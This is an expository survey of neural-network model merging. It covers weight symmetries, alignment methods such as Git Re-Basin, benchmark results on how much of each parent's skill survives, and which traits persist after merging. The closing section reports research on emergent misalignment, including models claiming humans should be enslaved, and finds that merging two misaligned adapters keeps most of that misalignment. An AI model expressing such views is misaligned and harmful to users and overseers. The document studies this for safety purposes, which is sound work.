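A unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. A common choice of function is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with one input x and two units that computes

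relu(x) − relu(−x).

This equals x for every input. The units' incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, −1). Swapping the units gives a second network whose incoming and outgoing weights are both (−1, 1). It computes the same function because the order in which the results are added does not matter. But averaging the two networks' weights gives a network whose weights are all zero, so it outputs zero for every input.

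Averaging the networks in unequal shares helps only gradually. If the first network has share s, the merged network outputs (2s − 1)²x, so a share of three quarters gives a quarter of the correct output. Copying whole units does not solve the problem either. Taking the first unit from the first network and the second from the swapped copy duplicates one unit and leaves out the other. The merged network then outputs 2 × relu(x), which doubles positive inputs and returns zero for negative ones.

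The n units in a layer can be arranged in n! (n factorial) orders, and the network computes the same function in all of them if each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. Two units have 2 orders, three have 6, and 512 have more than 10¹¹⁶⁶. The total for a network is the product of the numbers for its layers. Ainsworth and colleagues count 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ equivalent arrangements for ResNet-50, so two separate training runs have essentially no chance of arriving at the same one.

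Two copies of the same randomly initialized network start with their units in the same order, but those units have no useful roles yet. Experiments by Frankle and colleagues suggest that the roles settle only during early training. Song and Zheng explain the success of merging fine-tuned models in the same way. Pretraining gives each unit a role, and fine-tuning changes those roles too little to break the correspondence between the models' units.

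Rescaling, like reordering, can change a network's weights without changing its function. Multiplying a relu unit's incoming weight by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 doesn't change the output. If both weights were originally 1, they become 4 and 0.25. Averaging the original and rescaled versions gives weights of 2.5 and 0.625, whose product is 1.56, so the merged unit's output is 56% too large. According to the tutorial by Raffel and colleagues, transformers, the architecture of most language models, have an even richer set of such symmetries.

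### Competing conventions in evolved networks

Researchers who evolved neural networks encountered this problem decades before developers began merging language models. Their programs kept a population of networks, selected the best and combined pairs by crossover, which takes some weights from one parent and the rest from the other. They called the problem "competing conventions" because two networks can express the same solution in different ways.

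*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) gives an example with three units. One parent has them in the order [A, B, C] and the other has them as [C, B, A]. Crossover can produce [C, B, C], which lacks A even though both parents had it. Some researchers gave up crossover for this reason and relied on mutation and selection alone.

Stanley and Miikkulainen's method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), keeps crossover but records the origin of each part. Networks start small and gain units and connections by mutation. Each new connection receives a historical marking, which its descendants inherit. When two networks mate, the program lines up connections with the same marking, even if their positions differ. Stanley and Miikkulainen compare this to the way cells line up corresponding genes before exchanging them, and argue that shared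 origin is direct evidence that two genes correspond. In model merging, if two models descend from the same checkpoint, a weight's position in the file serves as its historical marking.

Networks without a common origin need another way to find matching parts. Thierens made an early proposal to sort each network's units by their biases, which gives every network a standard order but ignores what the units do. In *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, Uriot and Izzo (2020) compared the units' behaviour instead. They fed the same images to both parents, recorded how strongly each unit responded to each image, and paired the units whose responses correlated best before averaging the weights. On two standard sets of small images, the offspring kept the parents' abilities and reached a lower loss than the parents on held-out data, whereas averaging without alignment damaged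 those abilities. Uriot and Izzo also point out that one network may have learned features that the other lacks, which no reordering can fix.

### Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues applied alignment to larger networks. Their method, Git Re-Basin, is named after loss basins, regions where loss stays low along a straight line between models. It reorders model B's units, without changing what the model computes, to bring its weights into the same basin as model A's. The paper offers three ways to choose the new order.

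1. Activation matching runs both models on the same data and pairs units with similar responses, much as Uriot and Izzo did. A standard algorithm finds the best pairing for each layer separately.
2. Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the order that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the choices depend on each other, and finding the best combination is computationally intractable in general. The program therefore improves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until no layer can improve further. This usually takes seconds to a few minutes.
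3. The third method searches for the order that gives the averaged model the lowest loss, using a conventional training loop. It gives the best results but costs far more computation.

In the two-unit example, weight matching would swap the second network's units back, and the average would then equal the original.

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. With weight matching, Ainsworth and colleagues were also the first to remove it between two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This worked only when the networks were much wider than usual, with many more units per layer. On the harder ImageNet task, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%. Alignment also failed to connect networks early in their training.

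A suitable order may still exist despite these failures, because nobody can check all the possibilities. But Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect. They conclude that connectivity depends on how networks learn and not only on their architecture, because ordinary training would not be expected to produce such weights.

Another experiment tested whether alignment could combine knowledge from different data. One model trained on 80% of the examples from half of CIFAR-100's 100 image classes and 20% of the examples from the other half, and a second model trained on the rest. The average of the aligned models had a lower loss across all the classes than either parent, but no better accuracy. An ensemble of the two models and a single model trained on all the data both did better than the average.

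Part of the remaining barrier can come from the strength of the signals inside the averaged network, because averaging can leave the units' outputs with a different distribution from the parents'. Song and Zheng describe a correction named REPAIR, which rescales these outputs after alignment. When there are more than two models, Git Re-Basin aligns each one with the average of the others, but that average may not work as a network if the others are not yet aligned. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) proposes merging the models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

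Ito and colleagues question whether wide networks need alignment. They averaged separately trained networks without reordering any units, and the merged network's accuracy approached its parents' as width increased. For a ResNet-20 with 32 times the usual width, the accuracy barrier was 2.7 points without reordering and 5.1 points with weight matching, though results varied widely between runs.

Ito and colleagues argue that the average of two very wide networks behaves like an ensemble of them. At layer ℓ, an equal average outputs roughly (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two parents' outputs. After four layers, each parent's signal has shrunk to about a sixteenth of its strength, but the merged network still predicts the class with the highest combined score. The scores are too close together to give sensible probabilities, so Ito and colleagues multiply them by a constant fitted on labelled examples.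 Without this step, the loss barrier remains. The effect also depends on the weight matrices having low rank, meaning that each parent uses only a few of the directions available in a wide layer. In the two-unit network, both parents use the same units for different purposes, so they cancel each other out. Ito and colleagues tested only small image-recognition tasks, so their result does not give developers a way to average separately pretrained language models.

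### Weight disentanglement

A common base usually solves the alignment problem, but it does not ensure that one task vector leaves the other tasks alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named the required condition weight disentanglement. For two tasks A and B, it says that

- on inputs from task A, the model W₀ + λ_Aτ_A + λ_Bτ_B gives the same output as W₀ + λ_Aτ_A;
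- on inputs from task B, it gives the same output as W₀ + λ_Bτ_B;
- on all other inputs, it gives the same output as the base model W₀.

The condition should hold for every pair of scaling coefficients in the range the developer wants to use. One can measure how far a model departs from it by counting the inputs on which adding the second task vector changes the prediction.

Disentanglement is a stricter requirement than a low loss barrier because the outputs themselves must stay the same. A barrier compares overall error along one line, and a model can keep that error low while changing many individual answers.

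Two models from one base can violate the condition if their tasks rely on the same weights. Suppose a model outputs wx, task A needs w to be 3, and task B needs it to stay at 1. Adding τ_A then changes the answers on task B, unless the network can distinguish the two tasks' inputs in some other way.

Task vectors that are harmless separately can also interfere when combined. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, might output u × v × x, with both weights at zero in the base model. Task vector A raises u to 1, and task vector B raises v to 1. Each one alone leaves the output at zero, because the other weight is still zero. Adding both makes the output x. The two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal and change different weights, so checking for sign conflicts or overlapping changes would not detect the interference. Real networks multiply signals through dozens of layers, so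 a change in one layer can alter the effect of a change in another.

This second kind of interference would disappear if the output responded to the weights in a straight line. Near the base model, one can approximate a network by

f(x; W₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; W₀) + τ · ∇f(x; W₀),

where the gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. In this linearised model the effects of task vectors simply add up. One might suppose that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning makes such small changes that the approximation is accurate. Raffel and colleagues summarise the answer of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues as "not really": ordinary fine-tuning is not linear enough to explain the results. Fine-tuning the linearised model itself did make task arithmetic work better. Linearity alone is still not sufficient, since the model wx is already linear in w and its two tasks conflict anyway. Each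 task vector must also have little effect on the other task's inputs, and that depends on what pretraining and fine-tuning have taught the network to separate.

### Different sizes and architectures

Models of different sizes do not have matching tensors, so a developer must first decide which weights correspond. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried the simplest solution, without any training, on language models from the Qwen family. To merge a model with 14 billion weights into one with 32 billion, they copied the smaller model's tensors into the larger shape, filled the new positions with zeros, and made the added layers pass their input on unchanged. This method matches tensors by name, layer number and attention structure, but does not align individual units by what they do.

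The enlarged 14B model worked as well as the original, scoring 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with the original's 87.8%. Averaging it with the 32B model gave the following results.

| Share of the 32B model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (enlarged 14B model) | 88.0% |
| 10% | 80.6% |
| 20% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 45.0% |
| 80% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 90.1% |

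At equal shares the barrier is about 88 points, nearly all of the parents' ability. Merges worked only when one parent supplied almost all of the weights. Even with a 90% share of the 32B model, the merged model gave slightly more correct answers, but its accuracy fell from 80.2% to 67.9% under a stricter scoring rule that also requires the expected answer format.

Fan and colleagues report that merging a 32B model with a 14B model raised its average score on 16 tests from 74.2% to 75.3%. The higher figure uses the best share of the 14B model for each test separately, so no single merged model achieved it. The best single merged model, with a 2% share of the 14B model, averaged 74.8%.

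They also worked in the other direction, cutting the 32B model down to the shape of a 3B model by discarding the weights and layers that did not fit. Cutting a model this way destroys its abilities. A version of the 32B model cut to the 14B shape scored 1.1% on GSM8K. Yet merging the version cut to the 3B shape into the 3B model, at a 2% share, raised the 3B model's GSM8K score from 65.7% to 70.3%. Random noise of matching size raised it to 68.1%, so about half of the gain did not require a second parent. Noise accounted for much less of the gain on RTE, a test of reading comprehension and inference, where the score rose from 64.3% to 65.7% with noise and to 72.6% with the merge. The same merged model got worse at programming, falling from 43.9% to 36.7% on one test. Merging seems to transfer something useful between the models, but only in small amounts and with some loss of other skills.

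Most other methods for combining different architectures require additional training. Fan and colleagues mention LS-Merge and FuseLLM. LS-Merge trains a separate model to translate weights into a shared compressed form before merging them. FuseLLM trains one model to match the source models' next-word probabilities on existing text, which makes it closer to distillation. Training-free alternatives such as ZipIt!, which matches similar features across networks, have mostly worked on small networks or on models that are already closely related.

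Another option is to connect the parents instead of averaging them. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (Guijt, Thierens and colleagues, 2025) combined medical-imaging networks that different institutions had trained on private data. Both networks were frozen, and small "stitching" layers were trained to translate the internal signals of one into the form used by the other. At a chosen point, the combined network averages the translated signals with the original ones. An ordinary ensemble performed better than the individual networks on data from several institutions, but worse on each institution's own data. Well-placed stitches recovered most of that loss and kept the ensemble's advantage on data from several institutions. Stitching can join networks with different architectures because it matches signals rather than weights. However, both parents must run at least as far as the stitch,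 so the combined network takes more computation to run than a merged model the size of one parent.

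## Which trained skills survive a merge

A merged model that has not collapsed can still be less useful than its parents. Researchers make three claims about merged models that are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that they keep most of each parent's skill, that they outperform the base model, and that they outperform their best parent.

Suppose a base model scores 40% on both a mathematics test and a French test. Fine-tuning raises one copy to 80% in mathematics and another to 80% in French, and neither copy changes in the other subject. If a merge of the two scores 70% on both tests, its retention is 75%, because it keeps 30 of the 40 points that each parent gained. The merge beats the base model on both tests, and its average of 70% is higher than each parent's 60%, but the mathematics parent is still better for someone who only needs mathematics.

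### Keeping each parent's skill

The clearest evidence on retention comes from parents with separate specialities. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with four open models of 2 to 9 billion weights, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. (Instruction tuning is general fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.) From each of these eight base models they trained five specialists, one each for following precise instructions, mathematics, programming, understanding several languages, and safety. They then merged the five and divided the merged model's score in each field by that field's specialist's score. The table gives the mean of these five ratios for plain averaging and for the worst and best of nine merge rules.

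| Base model | Plain average | Worst rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained | 66.4% | 61.7% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained | 57.0% | 57.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 81.1% | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 89.4% | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9% | 84.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4% | 91.6% | 98.6% |
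| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3% | 88.2% | 106.5% |

Across all eight base models, the rules ranged from 83.0% for Fisher merging to 89.7% for Localize-and-Stitch, which finds the weights that matter most for each task and adds only those changes to the base. Plain averaging reached 83.1% and needs no tuning, whereas He and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings each for TIES and DARE. They write that merges of the larger pretrained models consistently recovered over 90% of the specialists' performance, but in their detailed results, seven of the nine rules stayed below 85% with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B.

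These percentages divide the merged model's score by the specialist's without subtracting the base model's score from either, so they don't measure retention, the share of fine-tuning's gain that survives the merge. The omission matters most when comparing weak and strong base models. Suppose a specialist scores 80% and a merge retains half of what fine-tuning added. If the base model scored 20%, the merged model scores 50%, which is 63% of the specialist's score. If the base model scored 60%, the merged model scores 70%, or 88% of the specialist's score. An instruction-tuned model can presumably do more of these tasks before specialist training, so part of its advantage in the table may come from how He and colleagues calculated the ratio.

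Part of the advantage may also be real. He and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives the specialists a longer shared history and leaves them closer together, which fits the evidence that copies merge well when they share their early training. The comparison between sizes is harder to interpret because they fine-tuned the 8B and 9B models at five times the learning rate of the smaller ones and gave the larger models' mathematics specialists an extra round of reinforcement learning.

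Size and instruction tuning also helped in a larger experiment with Google's PaLM-2 models. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* tested models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights, each with and without instruction tuning. The researchers trained specialists in eight kinds of language task, including summarisation, sentiment analysis and topic classification, and made 384 merges of two to eight specialists using four merging rules. The merged models came closest to the specialists' performance when the base was large and instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning helped more as more specialists were merged, and larger models could successfully combine more of them. At the largest sizes, the four rules gave very similar results. The researchers again divided the merged models' scores by the specialists' without subtracting the base model's, so the same caution applies to the advantage of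 strong base models.

### Doing better than the base model

A merge of specialists should beat the base model in the fields where the specialists trained, but it can do worse elsewhere. He and colleagues also tested their merged models on tasks the base models already did well: general knowledge, reading comprehension, medical questions and translation from French. The merged models averaged between 86% and 92% of the base models' scores, depending on the merging rule.

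The choice of merging rule involves a trade-off between performance in the specialists' own fields and performance on other tests. Task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient kept 87.2% of the specialists' performance in their fields, compared with 83.1% for plain averaging. On the other tests, it kept 88.3% of the base model's performance, compared with 91.0% for averaging. A larger coefficient adds more of what the specialists learned, but moves the model further from the base and causes more forgetting. He and colleagues found that single models trained on all the specialists' data, the usual alternative to merging, generally did better than merges in the five trained fields but forgot more outside them.

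The PaLM-2 researchers report a better outcome on four kinds of task that no specialist had trained on, including sentence completion and working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses. With strong base models, performance on these tasks rose as they merged more specialists, and merges of eight large specialists often did better than a single model trained on all eight kinds of task. The tests came from the same collection of prompted tasks as the training data, so training on one kind may have helped with the others. He et al. chose subjects in which the base model was already good, where fine-tuning had more to damage.

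Few developers have a matched set of specialists to merge. Hitit and colleagues tested merging with fine-tunes that were already public. They collected twelve for each of four instruction-following models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. These included models for finance, medicine and Italian, and one for evaluating offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. For each base model, they drew 15 random groups of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, merged each group under six rules, and also merged all twelve. They scored every model on 16 standard tests, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning.

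Only a quarter of the fine-tunes beat their base model on these tests, and on average they scored 1.11 points lower. Hitit and colleagues found that task arithmetic was the only one of the six rules that reliably turned such parents into a better model, and the gain was usually less than one point. The table shows task arithmetic's results averaged over the four base models. The last column comes from a formula explained below.

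| Models merged | Merges that beat the base | Mean change in score | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 25% | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 | +0.83 |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 | +0.92 |
| 10 | 100% | +0.93 | +0.98 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 | +1.02 |

In these experiments, "task arithmetic" was a plain average of the parents' weights, because Hitit and colleagues set the scaling coefficient to 1 and had MergeKit divide the sum of the task vectors by the number of vectors. Without that division, accuracy fell quickly as they raised the coefficient.

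It may seem odd that averaging models that are mostly worse than the base can produce a better one. One possible explanation is that averaging dilutes the damage from fine-tuning faster than it dilutes the benefit. Suppose each fine-tune brings a benefit, a, proportional to the size of its changes, and damage, b, proportional to the square of their size. In an average of n models, every task vector shrinks to 1/n of its length. The n benefits of a/n add up to a, and the n damages of b/n² add up to b/n, so

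change in score = a − b/n.

This assumes that the task vectors do not affect each other, which is plausible because Hitit and colleagues found them nearly at right angles. With a set to 1.21 and b to 2.32, the formula matches the results for one and for twelve models and comes within 0.13 points of the other five. If the formula is right, the merges gained mainly by reducing the harm that each fine-tune had done to general ability, and adding more models of the same kind could raise the score by only about another 0.2 points. The close fit does not prove this explanation, since other formulas that level off would fit too.

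The more elaborate rules did less well. Hitit and colleagues found that TIES worked best with a scaling coefficient of 0.1, which keeps the merged model close to the base, and its average gain never exceeded 0.2 points. Model Stock also stayed close to the base. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which rebuild the combined task vector from its main directions, moved the weights much further and lowered the average by 2.4 and 5.4 points, respectively, when all twelve models were merged. The sixth method, Subspace Boosting, strengthens the weaker directions of a merge made by another rule. Applied to task arithmetic, it lowered the average by 4.5 points for two models but raised it by 1.1 points for twelve, about the same gain as task arithmetic alone.

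An average over many tests can hide a large change on one of them. The Iso-C merge of all twelve Llama 3.2 3B fine-tunes improved by 13% on PROST, a test of physical reasoning, while its average over the 16 tests fell by 2.5 points.

These small gains are compatible with the high scores in MergeBench. Five of the twelve fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 3B were the MergeBench specialists. MergeBench tested merged models on what the parents had learned, while Hitit and colleagues gave equal weight to 16 general tests, none of which involves programming. If a fine-tune raises the score on one test by 10 points and the merge keeps 8 of them, the average over 16 tests rises by only half a point. A merged model can therefore keep most of a skill and still have almost the same average score as its base.

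The two studies also differed in their parent models and tuning. He et al. gave each specialist a distinct job, trained them all in a similar way and, for most merging rules, chose settings using practice tasks from the same five fields. Hitit et al. used public fine-tunes, which vary in quality and some of which pull general behaviour in opposite directions. They think these inconsistencies, rather than merging itself, explain why the elaborate rules failed.

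Hitit and colleagues merged three medical and three mathematical fine-tunes of Qwen3 4B, and did the same for Qwen3 8B. On medical tests, the merge of all six models did almost as well as a merge of the three medical models alone, and the mathematical results were similar, so adding a second speciality lowered scores only slightly. The comparison does not show how much skill was lost by merging models within one speciality, because the merges were compared only with each other and not with the individual fine-tunes.

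### Doing better than the best parent

Merged models most convincingly beat their best parent when all the parents trained for the same task, as in the ImageNet model soup and the average of three training runs for Limite 1B. Averaging can cancel out errors that differ between runs, and it keeps the skill they share.

For parents with different training goals, the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Hitit and colleagues report that task arithmetic usually beat the best of the twelve fine-tunes for three of their four base models, by up to 1.7 points. But the scores they used for the best fine-tunes are unreliable. For Qwen3 4B, the model listed as best scored 54.5%, and nine of the twelve fine-tunes beat it. That score is also below the base model's 55.3%, although elsewhere in the paper three of the fine-tunes beat the base. The true best fine-tune must therefore have scored higher,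 so the merge's advantage, if any, was smaller than reported.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more trustworthy because correcting the error strengthens it. No merge of four or more models reached the 59.0% recorded for the best fine-tune, and the merge of all twelve fell 0.6 points short. Two individual fine-tunes scored above 59.0%, so the gap to the actual best was even larger. A developer would have done better by picking the strongest public model than by merging all twelve.

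For one base model in MergeBench, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, five of the nine rules produced merges that scored above 100% of the specialists' performance on average across five fields. Each of these merged models must have beaten the specialist in at least one field. Training in one field may have improved performance in another, as when practice in mathematics improves programming. Fine-tuning may also have made a specialist worse than its base model at its own tests, and merging may have undone some of the harm. The average cannot distinguish between these explanations.

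### Merged specialists in released models

Cohere's Command A is the main documented case of a large released model made by merging specialists. The *Command A* report credits merging with "expert-level performance across diverse capabilities within a single model". According to a more modest summary by Hitit and colleagues, the merged model kept a significant part of the experts' performance in their own domains but did not surpass them. When Cohere's engineers raised one expert's share of the merge, performance in other domains suffered unpredictably. The benefit was a single model that runs on two A100 or H100 graphics processors, whereas separate experts would each need their own memory.

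Other laboratories have used merging more cautiously. He et al. note that Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 trained with different settings, which is closer to a model soup than to a merge of specialists. Hitit et al. mention that the developers of Granite Embedding R2 merged models trained for different objectives and used the result as a teacher for distillation.

### Why some updates survive better than others

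Averages over specialities also hide differences between individual skills. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how well individual updates survive merging. They merged an update with a random set of others, tested whether the model could still do what the update had taught it, and repeated this with new random sets. The update's mergeability score is its average result across these merges.

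In their most detailed experiment, Rahamim and colleagues used each update to teach Llama 3.2 3B a single fact. They first asked the model 1,931 eight-option multiple-choice questions. It got 824 wrong, and for each of these they trained a separate adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page. This corrected 639 answers. They then merged each successful adapter with 50 others at a time using KnOTS, which puts adapters into a common set of directions before combining them.

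Some facts survived nearly every merge and others almost none, which would be unlikely if all updates had the same chance of surviving. The best predictor of survival was the gap between the probabilities the base model gave to its most likely wrong answer and to the right answer. For example, if it gave the wrong answer 30% and the right answer 25%, the gap was 5 points. Updates that closed small gaps survived more often. The difficulty of the training text hardly mattered, and neither did the size of the update, which had a correlation of about 0.1 with survival.

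We would expect this from dilution, because a weakened update is still enough to correct an answer that was nearly right. Percentage retention may therefore be less informative about a fact than about a broad skill, because a multiple-choice answer flips at a threshold. A stricter test would also score each merge without the update, since 50 unrelated adapters could be enough to correct a nearly right answer.

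Rahamim and colleagues found the same trend in 81 adapters for whole language tasks, on which the fine-tuned models were at least 99% accurate. Merged models were more accurate on tasks that the base model already did well. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with single facts, because the mergeability score here is the merged model's accuracy, unadjusted for what the base model could already do. The single-fact experiment largely avoids this problem because the base model had answered every question wrongly.

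Rahamim and colleagues also conclude that mergeability is mainly a property of the update and not of its partners. To test this, they combined updates that had survived every merge with partners from each level of mergeability, and the updates did about equally well in every group. But they had selected these updates because they survived merges with random partners, so the test was unlikely to find them fragile. The test also doesn't show whether an update that survives half of its merges does so by chance or because of its partners. The merge rule matters too, since the link between mergeability and the base model's knowledge disappeared when they averaged the adapters without KnOTS, perhaps because few updates then had intermediate scores.

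In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that mergeability is a property of a single model. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, on 20 recognition tasks and merged all 190 possible pairs using five merging rules. Before merging, they took 28 measurements of each pair, including the angle between the task vectors, the overlap between the main directions in which the two models had changed, the similarity of their internal signals, and the distance between their gradients, which describe how each model would change with further training.

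Zhou and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of the 28 measurements to the results, leaving out one task at a time and predicting the pairs that included it. The correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the rule and the version of CLIP, which corresponds to between about a fifth and about half of the variation in results. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under all five rules, but the other useful measurements varied by rule. Some pairs of rules shared only two of their five most important measurements. Zhou and colleagues conclude that how well a model merges depends on its partner and the merging method.

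The two groups measured different things, so both can be right. One can think of the survival of model A's skill, when merged with model B, as a sum:

survival = overall average + sturdiness of A + gentleness of B + effect specific to the pair.

Rahamim and colleagues averaged over many random partners, which removes most of the last two terms. Each merge also contained 50 partners, so the random sets would have been similar. When they merged only a few adapters, high-scoring updates no longer did consistently better than low-scoring ones. Zhou and colleagues merged just two models, where a single partner has the greatest influence.

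Zhou and colleagues averaged the results for both tasks in a pair, so their scores don't show how well one parent's skill survived. A fragile partner lowers the average even if it does no harm to the other model. Some of their pair measurements may also reflect the two models separately. For example, if two gradients of lengths p and q are at right angles, the distance between them is √(p² + q²), which depends only on their lengths. The overlap between the main directions of change does depend on the pair, and more overlap predicted better merges under all five rules. Partners therefore probably matter to some extent, as they must in principle when two tasks need different values of the same weight. To find out how much, researchers would have to merge each model with many partners, one at a time, and score only that model's skill. They would also need to test language models, since Zhou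 and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

Both groups tried to put their findings to use. Rahamim and colleagues gave larger shares to updates for tasks on which the base model was weak, making each share proportional to

exp[(1 − base accuracy) ÷ T],

where T controls how unequal the shares are. With T at 0.5, for example, and two tasks at 20% base accuracy and two at 80%, each weak task gets a share of 38% and each strong one 12%. In a trial with four tasks, the two weak ones kept more of their fine-tuned performance than under equal shares, and the strong ones lost little or nothing. Zhou and colleagues instead changed the fine-tuning, adding a penalty for large gradients to keep the models closer to their base. The merged models' accuracy, relative to their parents', rose from 93.0% to 93.4% on average over the five rules, although it fell slightly under TIES.

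## Traits held by both parents, by one, or by neither

A merge mixes whatever its parents have learned, including things their developers never wanted. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, gave the first clear statement of what survives: averaging tends to keep knowledge that the parents share and to lose knowledge that only one of them has. They saw the loss as potentially useful, because a developer could use it to remove biases or private data. They also proposed a rough rule for any trait:

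lowest parent's score ≤ merged model's score ≤ highest parent's score

If both parents have the trait, the range is narrow and the merged model should have it too. If only one has it, the range is wide and the rule predicts little. If neither has it, the rule implies the merged model also lacks it.

### Shortcuts, biases and memorised text

Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They gave each copy a shortcut by adding special tokens to part of its training data that revealed the answer through a simple pattern, such as which of two tokens came first or which appeared more often. They trained each copy until it could use its shortcut with over 95% accuracy. Averaging two copies with different shortcuts preserved their ability to judge reviews, but both shortcuts weakened around the midpoint between the parents.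 An average of six copies with six different shortcuts scored close to chance on every shortcut. It also judged ordinary reviews better than its parents did, exceeding the upper limit in the rule. A single model trained on all six datasets still learned most of the shortcuts.

In another test, two copies shared one shortcut, and each also had one of its own. The averaged model kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and mostly lost the other two.

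Two parents can also pass the same test in different ways. One copy of a model learned to detect one token, and another learned to detect that token only when it was next to a second one. The first rule also gives the right answers on the second rule's test, so both parents scored perfectly on it. At weights interpolated between the two parents, accuracy still dropped around the point where the model switched from one rule to the other. Equal scores are therefore weaker evidence than a shared mechanism that a trait will survive merging.

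In the second experiment, Zaman and colleagues trained one classifier on tweets in which 80% of the positive examples came from men and 80% of the negative ones from women, and another on tweets with the same imbalance between young and old authors. They averaged the two classifiers' weights and measured bias by how differently a classifier labels the two groups overall and by how much its rate of correct answers differs between them.

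| Bias and measure | Share of the biased parent | Biased parent | Merged model | Bias remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, overall labels | 30% | 0.185 | 0.063 | 34% |
| Age, correct answers | 30% | 0.088 | 0.028 | 32% |
| Gender, overall labels | 60% | 0.122 | 0.047 | 39% |
| Gender, correct answers | 60% | 0.081 | 0.043 | 53% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the age and gender results come from two different merges, each with shares chosen to suit the bias being measured, so no single model achieved all four. In three of the four rows, the remaining bias is close to the biased parent's share, as simple dilution would produce. A model trained on both datasets together was more accurate than the merges and had less gender bias, but more age bias. Combining the data helps here because each dataset is balanced in the way the other is not.

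For the third experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 three times, each time on 3,000 news passages, 1,000 of which were in all three sets. They measured memorisation by comparing how probable a passage is under the original GPT-2 and under the fine-tuned model. The original model scores 1, and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each parent scored 0.22 on its own passages. The model made by averaging the parents' weights scored about 0.66 on passages that only one parent had seen and 0.24 on the shared ones. Counting the original GPT-2 as zero memorisation, the averaged model retained about 44% of the parents' memorisation of unshared passages and 97% for shared ones.

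Merging thus weakened these memories without erasing them. The parents scored about 1.5 on passages they had never seen, so one could still tell from a score of 0.66 that a passage had been in a parent's training data. Merging therefore protects privacy poorly, though better than training one model on all the data, which gave a score of 0.32.

### Measuring an emergent trait

Zhou and Rodolà asked the same question about emergent traits in larger models. One of their two test cases is emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report that models with this misalignment can claim that humans should be enslaved. Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters that had learned to give either bad medical advice or risky financial advice, using one of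 each kind for Qwen2.5 14B and one of each for Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhou and Rodolà measured the emergent trait with eight general questions and the trained trait with eight matching questions set in the adapter's own field. One general question is about feeling bored. The medical version is set in a hospital, and the financial version reads "I'm waiting in a bank and I feel bored. What should I do?" Only the setting changes, so the two rates are comparable. The medical questions came with the released adapters. The researchers wrote the financial ones themselves before generating any answers, and they recommend treating the medical results as the main evidence.

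A language model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, and coherent answers with low alignment scores counted as misaligned. A second judge from another developer rescored 621 answers with their sources hidden. The two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A human who rated 62 answers agreed with the first judge on 90% of them, a kappa of 0.80. This agreement supports the yes/no verdicts, but one person's ratings of 62 answers cannot rule out subtler biases that both language models share.

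### Two misaligned parents

When both parents were misaligned, the merged model kept between 83% and 96% of their broad misalignment, whatever their shares. This is the pattern that Zaman and colleagues found for shared shortcuts, and a little algebra shows how it could arise. Suppose the two task vectors have a common part c and private parts a and b:

τ₁ = c + a and τ₂ = c + b, so ½τ₁ + ½τ₂ = c + ½a + ½b.

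Averaging the two parents' weights keeps the part they have in common, c, at full strength and halves the part unique to each. If misalignment comes mostly from c, it remains in any mixture of the two.

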